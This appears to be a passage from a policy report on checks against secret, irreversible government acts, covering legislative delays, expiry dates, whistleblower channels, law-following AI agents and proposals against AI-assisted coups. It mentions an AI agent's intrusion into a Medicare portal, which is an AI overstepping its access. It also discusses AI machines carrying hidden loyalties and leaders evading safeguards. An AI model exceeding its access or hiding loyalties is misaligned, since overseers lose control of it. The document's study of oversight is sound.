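A delay gives objectors time to act, provided that someone outside the government knows a decision is pending. For large arms sales, American law requires the president to notify Congress and then wait, usually 30 days, or 15 for close allies. But the president, whom the delay is meant to restrain, can skip it by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 arms deals worth about $8 billion, mostly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, after legislators had held some of them up.

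Expiry dates have a better record, at least for continuing policies. In 2013 the House narrowly failed to end the NSA's collection of telephone records. Two years later the law behind the programme was due to expire on 1 June, and its supporters could not get the majority they needed to renew it unchanged. The law lapsed for a day, and Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. The power would have expired without any president's agreement.

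A legislature could set an expiry date on permission to prepare an irreversible act, such as the authority to run a secret AI project or to connect AI systems to weapons. Officials would then have to seek approval again before the final step, since an expiry date cannot stop a missile already in flight. Expiry dates would also limit the obligations a programme can accumulate between votes.

### Protected channels for insiders

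Szilard sent his petition up the chain of command in 1945, but an assistant filed it and it went no further. A protected channel is supposed to let an insider bypass people who would block a concern in this way. Under a 1998 American law, an intelligence employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. If it seems credible, the agency head has seven more days to pass it to Congress.

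An intelligence officer used this route on 12 August 2019 to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate his rival Joe Biden. The White House was holding back nearly $400 million in military aid at the time. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it. On 9 September the inspector general told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, and on 11 September the White House released the aid.

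Other people were also pressing for the money, so the complaint may not have been decisive, but it reached Congress while the outcome could still change. It took four weeks to get there, one more than the law allows, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Such a channel is fast for oversight but very slow compared with a military strike. It works best on plans that take months to prepare, and only if an insider understands what is being planned.

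### AI systems that obey the law before their users

If AI replaced many of those insiders, the AI systems might have to refuse unlawful orders instead. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose legally requiring AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break those laws. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and expect a government staffed by such agents to be much more prone to tyranny.

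Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can already read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language with some reliability. Future agents might find the relevant law, notice when it changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Designing AI agents to follow the law also has a precedent in the rules for human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, explains that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot escape responsibility by delegating illegal work.

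O'Keefe and colleagues want this duty built in because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued afterwards, which is one of the conditions under which Shavell preferred rules set in advance. In a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before giving an agent government power, someone should verify that it obeys the law, including when a user tells it to break the law.

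An agent of this kind can only enforce limits that the law contains. Under sole authority, the law does not clearly forbid a president from ordering a nuclear first strike, so a perfectly law-abiding system might relay the order. Markey's bill would give it a definite rule to apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and an act that is harmless when one person does it may be dangerous when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to establish in software. A leader might be able to divide a seizure of power into thousands of steps, each lawful.

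Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose a military system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of lawful ones. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, then out of 100,000 orders it will rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 999. Only about one refusal in eleven would be correct. Commanders would soon demand an override, and a leader planning something illegal could use it too. It would be better to send refused orders to a human lawyer or judge who does not answer to the commander. With these invented numbers, that official would review 1,098 orders instead of 100,000.

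Some of these problems may be solvable, but the field is young. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still describes the technology as "plausibly desirable".

### Spreading control over AI

In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers write rules against their models helping with a coup, and make those rules difficult for executives to evade. Staff could use models without safety guardrails only through a system that logs each use, or with several people's permission. Different teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. Developers would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model.

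They want companies to tell outsiders what their models can do and who is using them, including models used only inside the company. Where publication would be dangerous, the information should still go to many employees, government officials, expert bodies, and several legislators from every major party. Independent auditors would check whether the information was true and the redactions justified. An AI system could also alert outside parties on its own if someone asked it to help with a coup.

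Davidson and his co-authors suggest keeping human officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only by going through subordinates. Alternatively, a large force might need orders from several people, and a court could veto an unlawful order. Contracts between companies and governments could give each side a veto over particularly dangerous projects. They cite the Quebec agreement as a model for sharing such power between countries.

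They also want armed forces to buy from several suppliers. The benefit depends on how much of the force a plot would need. Suppose there are three suppliers of equal size, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its machines:

- If a plotter needs all three fleets, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1 per cent.
- If two are enough, the chance is 2.8 per cent.
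- If one is enough, the chance is 27 per cent, which is worse than with a single supplier.

The last case is a real concern because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Each fleet has to be too small to succeed alone but able to resist the others. The suppliers must also be independent. If all three used the same AI model to design their machines, one hidden loyalty could spread to every fleet, so Forethought would also involve several AI developers. These measures don't help if all the machines openly obey the same president.

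Better software could also speed up review, though it can shorten the reading far more than the debate that follows. In the earlier example of a secret operation, learning first was worth 63 and acting first with reliable later review was worth 64, because waiting reduced the possible gain from 100 to 90. If AI tools could check the intelligence and legal reasoning fast enough to cut that loss to 5, learning first would be worth 0.7 × 95 = 66.5, making it the better choice even for a reversible act. But reviewers need access to the plan, and they should not depend on tools from the organisation they are reviewing.

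Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It replies that limits built into contracts and software are harder for a leader to cancel alone, and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. Leaders also have a reason to agree to the limits early, while none of them knows who will have the strongest systems.

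The table applies the three questions to each of these checks.

| Check | Does it operate before the act? | Can the actor switch it off? | Does it work in secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress must authorise first use | Yes | Not lawfully, but a president might defy it | No, a declaration of war is public |
| Defense secretary certifies legality | Yes, perhaps by minutes | Largely, by replacing the secretary | Yes |
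| Notice to a few legislators | Usually | Yes, by telling them late | Yes |
| Public rule, secret details | Yes for the rule, no for the details | Partly, by claiming the policy itself must stay secret | Yes, if its existence is public |
| Compulsory delay | Yes | Often, by declaring an emergency | Only if an outsider knows of the plan |
| Expiry date | Only for steps still to come | No, renewal needs a new vote | Partly, since legislators may not know what they are renewing |
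| Protected channel for insiders | Sometimes | Partly, by delaying complaints | Yes |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Yes | Yes, if the leader can alter or replace it | Yes |
| Several people must approve use of AI without guardrails | Yes | With difficulty, if the software enforces it | Yes |
| Several AI suppliers | Yes | Slowly, through new contracts | Yes |
| AI-assisted review | Yes, if reviewers see the plan | Yes, by withholding the plan | Yes |

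The executive can easily weaken most checks that work in secret, and the most binding check, a vote of Congress, is public. Combining the two could help: a public law could require a small group from both parties to consent in secret to irreversible secret decisions, and officers or AI systems could refuse any order that arrived without that consent.

### The AI rules in place at the end of 2026

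Evaluators embedded in AI companies come closest to an advance check, because they may see a model before its release and while the company is using it internally. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The companies made these pledges voluntarily and could withdraw them. OpenAI can also withhold some material from its evaluators, and company pledges don't give anyone access to a government's own secret projects.

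The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. Internal controls can operate before a decision, but no court can enforce the accord. An overseer the president appoints is also poorly placed to stop him from misusing AI.

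From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans in advance and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of realising that they have happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, so a similar rule in Australia would have cut the lag from 84 days to about 58, assuming that the intrusion counted as an incident. In Illinois, audits of AI developers begin in 2028. At the recent pace, time horizons would double at least three more times before then. Neither state can control how the federal government uses AI for national security.

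The European Commission has had the strongest legal powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, restrict their availability on the European market or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It could stop some dangerous models before they caused harm. But the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Those exclusions cover much of what a government or company would do in secret before a decisive act.

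### Emergencies, leaks and captured overseers

The most serious drawback of any advance check is that it may delay a justified act. If a consent rule had stopped a president from destroying a weapon minutes before its use, the delay would have killed people. The best remedy is to exempt true emergencies and define them narrowly. Retaliation may need such an exemption, but van Buuren's estimate of two or three days for a first-use decision leaves time to reach a few legislators. The exemption should depend on a fact that somebody else can verify, such as a confirmed nuclear launch. Otherwise, the official who wants to act also decides what counts as an emergency, as happened with the arms sales of 2019.

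Consultation also adds people who might leak. Grimes's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Even if each legislator were 100 times as likely to talk as an insider in his leakiest case, which means a yearly chance of 0.0245, telling eight of them a week in advance would add a risk of

8 × 0.0245 × 7/365 ≈ 0.4 per cent

Legislators may leak more readily than the people preparing a raid, especially if they oppose it, and one leak can get soldiers killed. But a raid that takes months to rehearse already involves many more people than the eight congressional leaders who could be briefed. A president who trusts all of those people but no legislator is probably worried about objections as well as leaks.

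Capture of the overseers is harder to prevent. Sagar worries about collusion and partisanship among them, and cites a Council of Europe inquiry as support. It found that European states had knowingly helped the United States transfer prisoners secretly and unlawfully, or had looked away, and had gone to great lengths to keep this from scrutiny. Several of those countries had stronger legislative oversight than the United States.

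Requiring consent from both parties reduces collusion but makes obstruction more likely. Suppose each party's overseer has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad plan and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good one, independently of the other. Both would approve a bad plan only 9 per cent of the time, but at least one would block a good plan 19 per cent of the time. That may be too much obstruction for an ordinary operation, but it may be reasonable for an irreversible one that could be proposed again or replaced by something milder if the overseers were wrong to block it. If refusing would be just as irreversible, as when hostages will be dead by morning, the overseers should count that loss too, and they should have to record their reasons so that later reviewers can judge them as well as the president.
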